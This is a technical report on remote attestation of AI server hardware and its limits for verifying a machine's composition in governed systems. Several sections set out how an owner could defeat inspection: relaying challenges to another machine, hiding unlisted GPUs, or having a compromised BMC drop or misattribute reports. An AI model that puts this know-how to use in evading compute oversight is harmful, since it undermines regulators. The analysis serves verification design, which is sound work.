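# Unattested components in AI server platforms: BMCs, switches, retimers and programmable logic

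## The parts of a GPU server and what attestation proves about them

An AI server contains graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training and running models, and dozens of other chips that feed, connect, power and supervise them. Most of those chips run firmware, which is low-level software stored on the chip or in a small memory beside it. In attestation, a chip signs a fresh statement of its identity and of the firmware or settings it holds. An outside party, the verifier, can check this statement without relying on the owner's word. Only some parts of a server can produce such a statement. For the others, the verifier has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a report from another chip or a physical inspection inside the case.

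The problem comes from ordinary data-centre security, where a cloud company wants to know whether a network card still runs the firmware its maker installed. It also arises in proposals to limit or report the use of AI chips, because a regulator who knows everything about one chip may still know little about the rest of the machine.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a typical GPU server. NVIDIA lists its parts as eight H100 GPUs with 640 GB of memory in total, two Intel host CPUs, ten ConnectX-7 network cards, ten solid-state drives and six power supplies, and gives its weight as up to 130 kg.

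The host CPUs run the operating system, load data and send work to the GPUs. They connect to the other devices over PCIe, the standard high-speed link inside computers. PCIe switches branch that link so that one CPU can connect to several GPUs, cards and drives, and a switch's configuration determines which devices can reach each other. A retimer sits partway along a link, where it cleans the signal and retransmits it so that it can travel further. All traffic on the link passes through the retimer, which does no routing.

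The GPUs communicate with each other mostly over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed link. Four NVSwitch chips join the eight GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second and control which GPUs can exchange data at that speed. Traffic to other machines goes through the ConnectX-7 network adapters. Eight of them connect the server to its cluster, and two carry storage and management traffic.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer with its own network port. It switches the server on and off, monitors temperatures, keeps an inventory of parts and installs firmware. It works even when the rest of the server does not. For example, the DGX H100 needs at least three of its six power supplies to boot, and with fewer, only the BMC stays available. A second controller, the HMC, does similar work for the tray that holds the GPUs.

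Programmable logic chips (CPLDs and the larger FPGAs) sit below the BMC. On a server board they often control the order in which parts receive power, the reset lines, and the presence signals the BMC uses to detect whether a part is plugged in. They start very early and stay on. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, new CPLD firmware takes effect only after an operator cuts mains power to the whole system. The power supplies, which convert mains current for everything else, also run firmware.

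These parts contain a lot of code from many companies. The version tables in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from 2026, have 26 entries, some of them alternative makes of the same part, and list eight suppliers besides NVIDIA. The retimers come from Astera Labs, and two of the PCIe switches come from Broadcom. The mix of parts also changes between generations. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for a newer eight-GPU server, lists four kinds of CPLD and no retimers.

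### From a server to a rack

The GB200 NVL72 spreads the same kinds of parts over a whole rack. The DGX version has eighteen compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, and nine switch trays, each with two NVSwitch chips, according to its user guide (NVIDIA, 2025). Each NVSwitch has 72 ports, so the rack has 1,296 ports, or eighteen for each of its 72 GPUs. The links between GPUs run from tray to tray through connectors and cartridges of passive copper cable at the back of the rack, whereas in the DGX H100 they stay inside one tray.

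Each compute tray also has a BMC, an HMC and two BlueField-3 cards, which are network adapters with their own processors and BMCs. With the nine switch trays, this brings the rack to 63 BMCs, not counting the HMCs. Two Ethernet switches at the top of the rack connect the BMCs in a management network separate from the one that carries training traffic. For the related GB300 rack, Lenovo's *Management options* lists monitoring the inventory, changing the system configuration and updating firmware as tasks of the compute tray's BMC. Whoever controls that BMC can therefore influence both what the tray contains and what it reports.

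Eight power shelves, each with six supplies, feed the rack, which draws about 120 kW. The shelf controllers have their own firmware. The release notes for this rack (NVIDIA, 2026) list the versions of that firmware and also list the switch tray's four CPLDs.

### How attestation works

The basic unit of evidence is the measurement, a short cryptographic hash of firmware or configuration. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash. A root of trust, the small piece of hardware that holds the device's signing key, starts the measurement process.

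The fullest public description of the procedure for servers is the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), from an industry group that Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded to share data-centre hardware designs. It requires layers. Code that nobody can alter hashes the first alterable firmware before running it, that firmware hashes the next layer, and so on upward. Where several measurements share one register, the device folds each new one into the last:

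new value = Hash(old value || input)

The two bars mean that the device joins the two strings end to end. Since nobody can run the hash backwards, later code can add to the record but cannot remove an earlier entry. Only a reset clears the record, so the specification forbids designs in which software alone could reset it while the device keeps running.

The root of trust can be inside the device (NVIDIA calls this an iRoT) or in a chip beside it (an eRoT). The DGX H100 has external roots for the host BMC and for the BIOS, the firmware that starts the CPUs. With an external root, the neighbouring chip produces the signature, which covers the firmware that chip has measured.

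The device first needs an identity that outsiders can recognise. In a secure facility, the maker gives each device a unique secret or lets the device generate its own, and the device derives a key pair, called the identity key, from that secret. The Open Compute Project recommends self-generation because a secret injected at the factory can leak from there. The maker then signs a certificate for the public half of the identity key, which the specification likens to a "trustworthy serial number". The identity key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs measurements. The certificates linking the attestation key to the maker form the certificate chain.

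An exchange between verifier and device then runs as follows.

1. The verifier asks for the certificate chain and checks every signature in it, up to a root key of the maker that it already holds.
2. It sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted. The interface in NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, which covers BlueField cards, takes one of 32 bytes.
3. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce.
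4. The verifier checks that signature. A recording of an old answer fails because it contains the wrong nonce. An impostor that has copied a good device's certificates fails because it lacks the private key.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the maker has published for good firmware. NVIDIA distributes its own in a file format named CoRIM.
6. It decides what to do with the device: admit it, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

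Passing attestation shows that a genuine device of a known make, with known firmware, answered after the verifier sent the nonce. This holds even when a hostile BMC carries the messages, because the BMC cannot forge the signature, though it can still drop messages. If the firmware sits in an external memory chip, someone could change it after the measurement and before the device runs it, which is why the Open Compute Project wants the device to validate such firmware on every read.

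In the Open Compute Project's model, no device attests to another device attached to it, so a part that doesn't sign its own evidence also goes unattested. A PCIe bridge, for example, may relay messages to the drive behind it, but it is not responsible for checking that drive.

### SPDM, DICE and Caliptra

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), maintained by the standards body DMTF, is the common protocol for the exchange above. It defines the messages one component uses to request certificates and signed measurements from another. Version 1.4.0 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) covers message formats and sequences but leaves policy to others, so a device can comply fully with SPDM even if the machine's owner ignores every response. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made a collection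 of the SPDM specifications an international standard.

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, derives keys from the firmware that booted. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a value that the device computes from its unique secret and a hash of the first code it measures. Further keys are derived from that value. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, which describes the version in Android phones, adds that each later piece of firmware gets its own identity, which depends on everything loaded before it. A device with altered or outdated firmware therefore gets different keys and cannot authenticate as a device with the good version.

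Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors, and it uses DICE to derive its keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project through the Open Compute Project. It appeals to verifiers because outsiders can read the design of the block that signs attestations, whereas most roots of trust are proprietary.

### Five grades of evidence

"Secure" and "attested" are loose words in product literature. Five grades, from weakest to strongest, separate the things that they can mean.

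1. Not listed at all. Neither the vendor's documents nor the machine's own inventory mention the part. This takes some care to establish, since a single list can mislead. The 2026 firmware tables for the DGX H100 leave out its ConnectX-7 cards, yet NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes the ConnectX-7 among the devices that support attestation.

2. Named in an inventory that another part reports. The BMC typically does the reporting. NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* addresses a DGX H100 retimer as an entry in the BMC's firmware inventory, and the sample inventory that NVIDIA prints for its switch BMC has an entry for a CPLD. An entry of this kind is only as reliable as the BMC and the wires through which the BMC learned of the part.

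3. Accepts only signed firmware updates. The part, or a chip that guards it, checks the maker's signature before installing anything. This protects an honest owner from tampering but gives a distant verifier nothing to check. Vendors' file names are weak evidence even for this grade. In the April 2026 release notes for the GB200 rack, the package for the switch tray's CPLDs has "prod-signed" in its name, which indicates that NVIDIA signed the package and leaves open whether the chips would refuse an unsigned one.

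4. Signs its own measurements on demand. The part can complete the six steps above. A part whose external root of trust signs for it belongs here too. The verifier also needs a published reference value, because without one it holds an authentic hash of unknown meaning.

5. Signs measurements tied to its place in the machine. The signed statement also covers something about position, such as the slot, or the identity of the device at the far end of a link. An NVSwitch that signed a list of the GPUs on each of its ports would reach this grade.

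A grade applies to a part on a particular platform at a particular date, since a firmware release can raise it. Parts without firmware also need some care. The Open Compute Project lets the operator decide whether to admit parts that cannot attest, and warns that a programmable device may masquerade as a fixed one.

### Why composition matters for a governed system

A governed system is a server or cluster whose chips are subject to enforceable limits or reporting duties. A rule for such a system might cap the number of chips in a cluster or restrict how they connect, as in proposals for fixed sets, which are groups of chips that communicate fast only with each other. Both rules concern the machine's composition, meaning which parts it contains, how many there are, and how they are joined. Valid signatures from 72 GPUs show that at least 72 exist, but they cannot rule out a seventy-third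 that does not respond. A hash of a GPU's firmware also does not show how the GPU is connected, because the hash is the same wherever the cables lead.

The Open Compute Project requires a verifier to check certificates, challenges and signatures, but makes it optional to compare the resulting inventory with a list of the devices that should be present. At the rack level, people do much of this comparison by hand. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* has installers tick off eighteen compute trays and nine switch trays per rack and confirm that the cabling is correct. Installers are looking for missing parts, which the owner wants them to find. An inspector of a governed system would also have to look for extra parts, possibly against the owner's wishes.

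## What signed measurements can prove, in theory, about a machine's composition

Suppose that a server should contain eight GPUs. A verifier challenges them and gets back eight reports, all fresh and valid. The verifier would like to conclude four things:

1. Each chip that responded is genuine and holds the firmware it reported.
2. No other GPU is present.
3. All eight GPUs are in this server.
4. The wiring among them, and from them to anything outside, matches what the owner declared.

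Only the first follows, because each report covers only the chip that signed it:

report = Sign(device key, nonce || measurements)

Nothing in the brackets depends on how many other chips exist, where this chip sits or where its links lead. A ninth GPU could share the same links and never send a report. One of the eight reports could come from a GPU in another building while an unregistered GPU occupies its slot. Or all eight GPUs could be in place but cabled to a second chassis that holds eight more. In each case the reports would be just as valid as those from an honest server, so the verifier needs other evidence, or an assumption, to rule these cases out.

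Even counting eight GPUs takes some care, since one GPU could answer eight times. The Open Compute Project requires each device to have a unique identity key, which lets a verifier spot duplicates. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, describe privacy-friendly trusted hardware that instead uses short-lived keys under a group signature, which shows only that some member of a large group signed. A verifier couldn't count such devices from their signatures.

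### Silent parts and relayed reports

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) defines a dropping attack, in the attestation of many devices at once, as one where an attacker discards every report that would reveal a compromised device. Whether this works depends on which reports the verifier expects. A verifier that expects eight GPU reports will investigate if it receives only seven, but dropping a ninth GPU's report still leaves the eight it expects. The owner may not need to intercept the ninth report, because a verifier won't challenge a GPU that isn't on its list. A list of expected parts therefore exposes missing and substituted parts, but is much weaker against additional ones.

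A signed measurement can be genuine but come from a different machine. Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), and described it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on a computer's main board that signs a record of the software the computer has loaded. When a user tries to check a PC with a trusted phone, malware on the PC forwards the phone's challenge to a second computer, which the attacker owns. The TPM there returns an accurate signed record of its own machine. The maker's certificate confirms that the signing key belongs to a TPM, but not that this TPM is inside the PC.

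Parno set the problem out in predicate logic. The user vouches that her computer C is physically secure, the attacker's machine M is not, and malware makes C report that M's TPM, T, is installed in C. The flaw is in one rule:

CompSaysOn(C, T) → On(T, C)

If a computer, C, reports that it contains a certain TPM, T, the user accepts that it does. With the other rules, the user can then prove both that C is trustworthy, because T is in a secure machine, and that C is untrustworthy, because T is in an insecure one. The user has to learn where T is from a source other than C to remove the contradiction. For the GPU server, the equivalent faulty rule is that a GPU must be in the server if the server passes on a report signed by that GPU.

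Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't solve this. Parno pointed out that an attacker who physically holds a TPM can extract its private key and give it to the malware, which then answers locally. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks costing under $1,000 that extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Once a key leaks, even the first of the four conclusions fails, because something other than the genuine chip can sign.

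A direct cable doesn't prevent relaying either. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues agree that a cable stops a nearby device from answering in place of the one under test, but malware inside the tested device can still forward the challenge to a remote device. They also consider a root of trust that answers only challenges arriving on a particular physical port, but the attacker can connect an accomplice challenger to the same port on the remote device. An inspector who plugs a laptop into a server's management port is therefore not much better off than one who connects over the internet. The remote device works correctly but can't detect the misuse, because a root of trust has no way of identifying the machine it is in. Their remedy has a person touch a fingerprint sensor wired to the root of trust, which another machine can't easily repeat, but server GPUs have no such sensor.

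*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes earlier work that divides the task into existence checking, which ordinary attestation does, and residence checking, which shows that the attesting hardware is in a specific device. Residence checking is still unsolved for ordinary cloud processors. Their trusted execution environments isolate a program or virtual machine from the rest of the software and sign reports about it. Rezabek and colleagues note that these reports certify what code is running but not where. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attacker combines a genuine report from a machine they can physically reach with a certificate chain published by a reputable organisation. Both pass verification, and nothing shows that they belong to different machines.

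### The collector problem

In a server, the BMC often sits between the verifier and the chip as part of its normal job, a position that malware occupies in a PC. For example, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the BMC on the GB200 switch tray as collecting reports internally, a step the outside verifier can't see.

A BMC running malicious firmware can't forge a GPU's signature, but it can leave a part out or forward a challenge to another machine. Unless the signature covers the slot, the BMC can also attribute a GPU's valid report to the wrong slot.

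*Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023), a design for the open-source BMC firmware OpenBMC, shows how much the list of parts depends on the collector. A background program on the BMC looks for parts and connects to those on the management bus that advertise SPDM. It has no general way to ask whether parts attached over PCIe support SPDM, so someone has to supply a list of device types for it to match. The program then finds the configuration entry for each part, fetches the part's certificates and waits for requests for measurements. It never challenges a PCIe part whose type is missing from the supplied list, even if everyone involved is honest. Sun also leaves it to the vendor to map a PCIe device's address to its place in the inventory, noting that no universal method exists.

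If the BMC itself attests that it runs trustworthy firmware, a verifier has less reason to fear that it drops or diverts reports. But the measurements would also have to cover the configuration that determines which parts the BMC queries, and even a trustworthy BMC can report only what its buses and presence signals show. To cheat at this point, someone needs either control of the BMC's firmware or settings, which BMC flaws can provide, or physical access to the wires behind it.

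### What the Open Compute Project requires

The most detailed public rules for collecting this evidence are the Open Compute Project's. They assume two kinds of root of trust, which Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* describes. A main one for the platform checks the system firmware and the peripherals, and every peripheral has its own, which reports to the platform. The attestation design gives each side duties of different strength:

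| Duty | Falls on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Supply certificates and sign answers to challenges | Component | Must |
| Signal a reset or other change of state | Component | Must |
| State its attestation capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power | Component | Should |
| Query possible attesters and record their capabilities | Platform | Must |
| Check certificate chains, challenges and signatures | Platform | Must |
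| Build an inventory with each part's authentication status | Platform | May |
| Compare that inventory with a list of expected devices | Platform | May |

The document is slightly inconsistent about the two optional duties. Its summary says the platform must determine which devices are present, and its discovery chapter says the goal is to list all security-relevant devices, including those that can't attest. The same chapter treats the discovery method as out of scope because it varies too much between buses and platforms.

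Two features could still help with composition. A platform may hold the main data bus in reset while it queries the parts over a side channel, and release the parts only if their responses pass its checks. Used strictly, this would keep a GPU that doesn't respond off the bus without anyone having to list it. The other feature is an optional counter that a device increments at each secure boot and includes in its attestation. Moving a GPU to another machine cuts its power, so the counter will have increased by the next inspection. The Open Compute Project warns that some devices also reboot in certain power states, which inflates the count.

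Both features depend on a trustworthy platform. The platform's verifier, which can run on the main processor, a trusted BMC, or a dedicated device or service, is designed to protect the system from untrustworthy parts. A regulator who suspects the owner can't simply adopt that verifier's conclusions.

### Component lists signed at assembly

If the server can't be the source of information about its own contents, that information has to come from someone else. According to *SGXIO* (2017), software checking a TPM must know that particular TPM's key in advance to stop a cuckoo attack. Parno considered having the user photograph a barcode on the computer's case that encodes a hash of its identity. This works if the user trusts the manufacturer and nobody has replaced the sticker.

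Platform certificates do the same job with a signature. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), the manufacturer signs a statement that a specific platform contains a specific TPM. The certificate may also list the platform's components. A reseller or integrator that later changes the platform can issue a delta certificate, which records only the change and refers to the previous certificate. The verifier follows this chain to reconstruct the current configuration. The issuer of a delta certificate must check that it adequately represents the changes, and may not alter or replace the TPM.

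The 2020 profile makes component serial numbers optional and lists them among properties that are "not security related". This works better for a company managing its inventory than for an inspector looking for hidden GPUs. A serial number is only text, and a compromised BMC can repeat it. The profile does allow a list entry to refer to the component's own certificate, which can tie the entry to a key.

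Version 2.1, which the Trusted Computing Group published in January 2026, covers roots of trust besides TPMs, including DICE, and presents the component list as a hardware bill of materials. Any entity can issue a certificate, so the verifier has to decide whose to accept. A companion specification the group published the same month sets out the certificates and reference values that suppliers of business PCs and servers provide to their customers, but leaves the tools for checking them to others.

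*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes such a check, built at NIST, the US standards institute, with laptops and servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and others. The vendor stores signed descriptions in each device. The buyer verifies the signature, then compares the description with the device's actual attributes, on delivery and periodically afterwards. The guide warns adopters to expect "gaps and challenges", partly because some of its tools were proofs of concept. The buyer holds the machine and wants an accurate reading of its attributes, but a distant inspector gets that reading from the server itself, so the collector problem applies again.

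In the eight-GPU example, a signed list of the GPUs' keys would let the verifier accept only those eight GPUs instead of any eight genuine ones, so a relay to an unlisted GPU would fail. But the list describes the server at assembly or at its last recorded change. If the owner has moved a listed GPU to another server, that GPU still signs correctly, and a relay can make it appear to be in its old slot. The verifier also wouldn't detect a ninth GPU if the owner added it without requesting a delta certificate. And the list doesn't establish how the parts are connected.

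Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes a system in which management software signs a policy for each machine. The policy lists every expected root of trust, with its unique hardware identity, its expected firmware and measurements, and an identifier for its physical location in the machine. When the intended hardware or software changes, the management software signs a new policy, and revocation numbers prevent old ones from being reused. The BMC only carries messages and is not specially trusted. Before a machine receives work, a remote verifier challenges its roots of trust and compares the results with the policy.

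The scheme handles swapped and missing parts well because the BMC doesn't write the list. It assumes that Google's records of its own hardware are right, which is reasonable when Google is both the operator and the verifier. The location identifier comes from those records, not from anything the chip senses. A regulator using the same scheme would have to control or audit the records.

Rezabek and colleagues also rely on a trusted host. Their scheme matches the boot measurements that appear in two signed reports, one from the processor and one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. They implemented it on Intel machines in Google's cloud; AMD's equivalent lacked the runtime measurements it needs. The scheme assumes that a cloud provider wouldn't tamper with its own chassis, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. *TEE Anchor* also excludes attackers with physical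 access to the organisation's own machines. These assumptions are sensible for a cloud tenant, but in a governed system the data centre's operator may be the party under inspection.

### Authentication and shared keys between neighbours

The parts at the two ends of a link are best placed to give evidence about wiring. Attesters don't verify one another in the Open Compute Project's model, so such evidence would go beyond it. If every GPU and every NVSwitch challenged the part on each of its ports and signed the result, for example that port 5 leads to the holder of a certain key, a verifier could assemble these statements into a map. If the map showed every port either leading to a listed part or disabled, a ninth GPU would have nowhere to attach. The verifier could then rule out extra parts by counting ports, but only on the links covered by the scheme. A ninth GPU attached through PCIe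 would go undetected unless the PCIe switches signed too.

Two proposals for smaller devices contain parts of this idea. In *simTPM* (2019), a TPM for phones authenticates the local boot code that sends it measurements, and its designers expect only a sophisticated hardware attack to break the binding. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose using a root of trust whose location the verifier has already established to help identify others. In a server, an inspector might verify one part by hand and use it to help identify the rest. Each further step then depends on sound firmware and keys in the part that helps.

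A relay attack can also defeat authentication between neighbours. An undeclared device in the middle of a link could forward the challenge to the declared GPU elsewhere and return the GPU's correctly signed answer. A check at start-up does not protect later traffic either.

The two ends can protect later traffic by agreeing on a secret key and using it on every packet, as IDE does on PCIe. A device in the middle can still carry or drop packets, but it can't read them or insert its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) applies a related test inside one machine. One piece of protected software encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key that only protected software on the same machine can derive, and a second piece has to decrypt it. If an attacker diverts the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. Two GPUs don't leave the factory with a shared secret like this, so they would have to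 agree on one over the link and authenticate each other while doing so.

A shared key identifies the two parts that exchange data, but not how far apart they are. That may be enough for a limit on fast connections, which concerns which chips can exchange data at speed. But to exclude the second chassis, every port would have to reject traffic outside a protected session, and the signed measurements would have to cover that setting. The scheme also fails if keys can be extracted through a part's firmware.

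### Limits on response time

A relay takes time, so a verifier could reject answers that arrive too late. This is distance bounding. It rests on the speed of light, c:

maximum distance = c × (measured time − shortest possible processing time) / 2

Parno judged it infeasible to use timing to check that a TPM was nearby, given the TPMs of 2008. They took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably between brands and even on a single chip. Light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computed one signature. Fink and colleagues nevertheless proposed using timing for this purpose in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011).

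The distance that timing can establish depends less on the length of the processing time than on how precisely the verifier knows it. By the formula above, an uncertainty of one millisecond corresponds to 150 km, and one microsecond to 150 m, which could span a whole data hall. A GPU two metres away in the next chassis adds only about 13 nanoseconds to the round trip at the speed of light, and somewhat more in a real cable. Timing might therefore rule out a GPU in another city but not one in the next rack. Relay equipment adds its own delay, which helps the verifier, but challenges that travel through a BMC are delayed by varying amounts, which adds to the uncertainty. How small the uncertainty can get has to be measured on real GPUs.

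The verifier also has to know the shortest possible processing time, because an attacker with a faster device of the same kind could use the time saved to cover the extra distance. An attacker with an extracted key could respond from inside the chassis without a relay. Timing also doesn't help with the ninth GPU, since it applies only to chips that respond.

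## Vendor documents on which parts sign evidence today

NVIDIA publishes two kinds of list that help sort a server's parts into the five grades. A firmware inventory names the parts whose firmware an operator can read or update, and a list of attesters names the parts that sign measurements. A part on the first list but not the second is a likely gap in attestation.

NVIDIA publishes both for the GB200 switch tray. For the DGX H100 and the compute trays, the comparison starts from the inventory alone. The inventory is still useful because external roots of trust run firmware and so have their own entries. For example, the entry HGX_FW_ERoT_FPGA_0 indicates a chip beside the FPGA that can sign for it. A missing entry is weaker evidence that a part cannot sign, because a part with an internal root of trust needs no such chip.

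### The GB200 switch tray

The switch tray has two NVSwitch chips, a BMC, an FPGA and a small computer module whose CPU runs NVOS, NVIDIA's operating system for switches. NVIDIA lists five external roots of trust on this tray that answer SPDM requests. Two cover the NVSwitches, and the other three cover the BMC's firmware image, the CPU's UEFI firmware (the modern form of BIOS) and the FPGA's bitstream, the file that configures its logic, respectively. A TPM connected to the CPU adds a sixth signed report, called a quote, on the NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings. A rack has nine switch trays, so a complete set is 45 SPDM reports and nine quotes.

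NVIDIA's *User Interface Redfish Commands*, from the manual for its switch BMC, includes a sample inventory with entries for the BMC, the CPU firmware, the FPGA and the five roots of trust. It also lists CPLD_0, which has no root of trust. According to the manual, CPLD_0 is the only component without a meaningful version. A verifier using this interface learns that the tray has a CPLD but nothing about the code in it.

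In its firmware guide for the DGX GB200 rack, NVIDIA (2025) tells operators to update all four of the tray's CPLDs, so either one inventory entry covers all four or three of them have no entry. In the NVOS manual, NVIDIA pairs the BMC and BIOS update files with firmware for their roots of trust, but lists no such firmware with the CPLD file. Because CPLDs often control presence signals, this gap in CPLD coverage also affects how far a verifier can rely on the inventory.

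The inventory also varies with the BMC's firmware. According to the manual, an early version omitted CPLD_0 and the two NVSwitches on one system. The manual's printed sample gives a total of eleven entries but shows only nine. The missing two are probably the NVSwitches, which appear in the manual's list of chassis parts. An inspector comparing inventories from two visits would need to know which BMC firmware version produced each.

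### What an external root of trust signs

Each component with an external root keeps its firmware in two flash memories, and the root measures both. A valid report from an NVSwitch's root shows which firmware is in the memories beside the switch and which copy booted. The report doesn't come from the switch chip itself and doesn't show the chip's current settings.

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* itemises the report for the switch tray. It has 64 numbered values, and NVIDIA publishes reference values for 28 of them. These 28 include:

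- hashes of both stored copies of the component's firmware, and of the copy that booted
- hashes of the root's own firmware, both the stored copies and the one now running
- hashes of the fuses that record which old firmware versions and signing keys the part should refuse
- the type of component the root is attached to, such as BMC or NVSwitch
- whether anyone has installed a debug token, and how many times

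A debug token gives engineers access that a production machine should not normally allow. NVIDIA's guide for the GB200 rack lists a factory reset after debug token use as a security requirement, and the signed count lets a verifier detect that someone has used a token.

NVIDIA labels the hashes of the two stored copies "cached", which suggests that the root reports values it computed earlier rather than rereading the flash for each request. If so, the verifier's nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the hashes it covers may be older. An inspector worried that the flash has changed since they were computed could ask for a restart before sending the challenge.

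Some signed values, such as the root's serial number, have no reference value because they differ from one unit to the next. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that its reference files leave out. A company checking its firmware can safely do this, but a regulator with its own list of registered parts would want the serial number, since it distinguishes one genuine tray from another. The root also signs a "tray enumeration ID", which might indicate position, though the table does not explain how the root obtains it.

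A machine that hasn't been tampered with can also fail the comparison just after an update. The component boots from the new copy, and a background process then overwrites the old one, which can take a few minutes. The reference values apply only when both copies are identical, so a report taken before the overwrite finishes will show a mismatch.

### How the BMC collects the reports

Redfish is a DMTF standard for managing servers over a network, and its ComponentIntegrity records are used for attestation. On the GB200 switch tray, the verifier logs in to the BMC and reads the list of five ComponentIntegrity records, one for each external root. It downloads a root's certificate chain, then sends the BMC a nonce and specifies which measurements to return. The BMC starts a background task, gets the signed response from the root over the management bus, and stores it for the verifier to collect.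 The verifier needs an account on the BMC, so a regulator would depend on the owner for access.

A report's signature does not cover the Redfish record around it. NVIDIA's sample record for the CPU's root of trust names the BMC as the component it protects, which is probably a documentation error. A verifier that relied on this field would attribute the report to the wrong component. The component type inside the signed measurements is safer to use.

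NVOS also provides the same reports through its management interface, NVUE. The nonce is optional there, and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't supply it. This is convenient for an owner checking its own machine, but it leaves an outside verifier without proof that the report is fresh, because someone who controls the BMC could return an old report with its old nonce to hide a later firmware change. The verifier can prevent this by always supplying its own nonce.

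Other makers' servers use the same standard. HPE documents ComponentIntegrity requests for iLO, its BMC, using a storage controller as the example. The nonce is also optional there, and one sample request omits it.

The verifier cannot get the TPM quote through the switch BMC and has to request it through NVOS, over network ports connected to the tray's CPU. It then has to match two kinds of report to the same tray. Both cover the UEFI firmware, but its hash is the same on every tray running the same release, so matching hashes do not show that the reports come from one tray.

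### Reference values and the bootloader

NVIDIA stores its reference values in files that it signs, called CoRIMs (Concise Reference Integrity Manifests). Each CoRIM contains one or more CoMIDs, which are sets of expected values for a particular kind of part. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*, updated in March 2026, describes three CoRIMs for the switch tray, one for each of three update packages. The verifier unpacks the files with a standard tool, picks the CoMID that matches the part, and compares the values.

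The BMC, the FPGA, the CPU firmware and the NVSwitches have CoMIDs, but the CPLDs do not. The two NVSwitches share one because they should run the same firmware except briefly during updates. Every BMC package contains an FPGA image, and NVIDIA asks operators to update the two together. An owner who updates only the BMC can end up with a combination that no single reference file describes if the FPGA firmware differs between the two releases.

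A TPM records measurements in numbered registers. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* assigns the bootloaders to register 4 but provides reference values only for register 0, which covers the core UEFI firmware, and register 7, which covers the Secure Boot policy. That policy governs whose signatures the machine accepts on boot software. A verifier therefore gets an authentic hash of the bootloaders but has no published value to compare it with. Checking the Secure Boot policy still gives the verifier indirect evidence that the machine would have refused an unsigned bootloader.

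Under the internet standards it follows, NVIDIA is both the endorser, which vouches for the devices, and the reference value provider, which supplies the hashes of good firmware. Anyone can build a verifier from the published files, but its conclusions still depend on NVIDIA's keys and list of good hashes.

### The DGX H100 and its successors

NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* prints a full DGX H100 inventory, checked against update packages from late 2023. It has 66 entries. Twelve are InfoROMs, small data stores belonging to the GPUs and NVSwitches, and 17 are external roots of trust. The remaining 37 are parts with firmware of their own, and they divide as follows:

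| Parts with an external root listed (17) | Parts without one (20) |
|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | 10 retimers |
| 4 NVSwitches | 6 power supplies |
| Host BMC and HMC | 2 PCIe switches on the motherboard tray |
| BIOS | Motherboard CPLD |
| FPGA on the GPU tray | Midplane CPLD |
| PCIe switch on the GPU tray | |

One of this server's three PCIe switches has a root of trust, and the other two lack one. Eight of the retimers are on the GPU tray and two are on the motherboard tray.

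NVIDIA's 2026 firmware table for the DGX H100 and H200 shows the same division. It lists roots of trust for the host BMC, system BIOS and GPU tray, but only version numbers for the CPLDs, power supplies, Broadcom PCIe switches and Astera Labs retimers. For newer machines, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* and *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* both list roots of trust for the host BMC and BIOS, but none for the CPLDs, Broadcom switches or power supplies.

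These tables do not settle whether the 20 parts can attest in some other way. There are three ways they might.

The Broadcom PEX89072 switch and the Astera Labs PT5161L retimer might have internal roots of trust. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* doesn't include either chip among the devices that support SPDM over the management bus, but this is weak evidence because the document covers NVIDIA's own networking products and is unlikely to list another company's chips. Broadcom's and Astera Labs' documentation for these models would be better evidence.

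The server's TPM, which is listed in the firmware table, might cover them, but a TPM holds only the hashes that boot software sends to it. On the GB200 switch tray, the TPM registers cover host firmware, boot software and settings, with no mention of CPLDs or power supplies. The firmware table doesn't show whether the DGX boot firmware records more than this.

The attested BMC might provide indirect evidence about an unattested component, such as a retimer, by faithfully reporting its version number. This is weaker evidence than a signature because the number still comes from the retimer or the wires to it, and is much easier to imitate. On the GB200 switch tray, the CPLD has no meaningful version to report.

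Reference values for these parts would be easy to maintain. NVIDIA's *Version 1.1.3*, the notes for a much earlier DGX H100 release, lists the same version numbers for the Broadcom switches and both sets of retimers as the 2026 table, and only slightly different ones for the two CPLDs. Published hashes of the switch and retimer images would have stayed valid for years, but they only become useful once something in the machine can sign measurements to compare with them.

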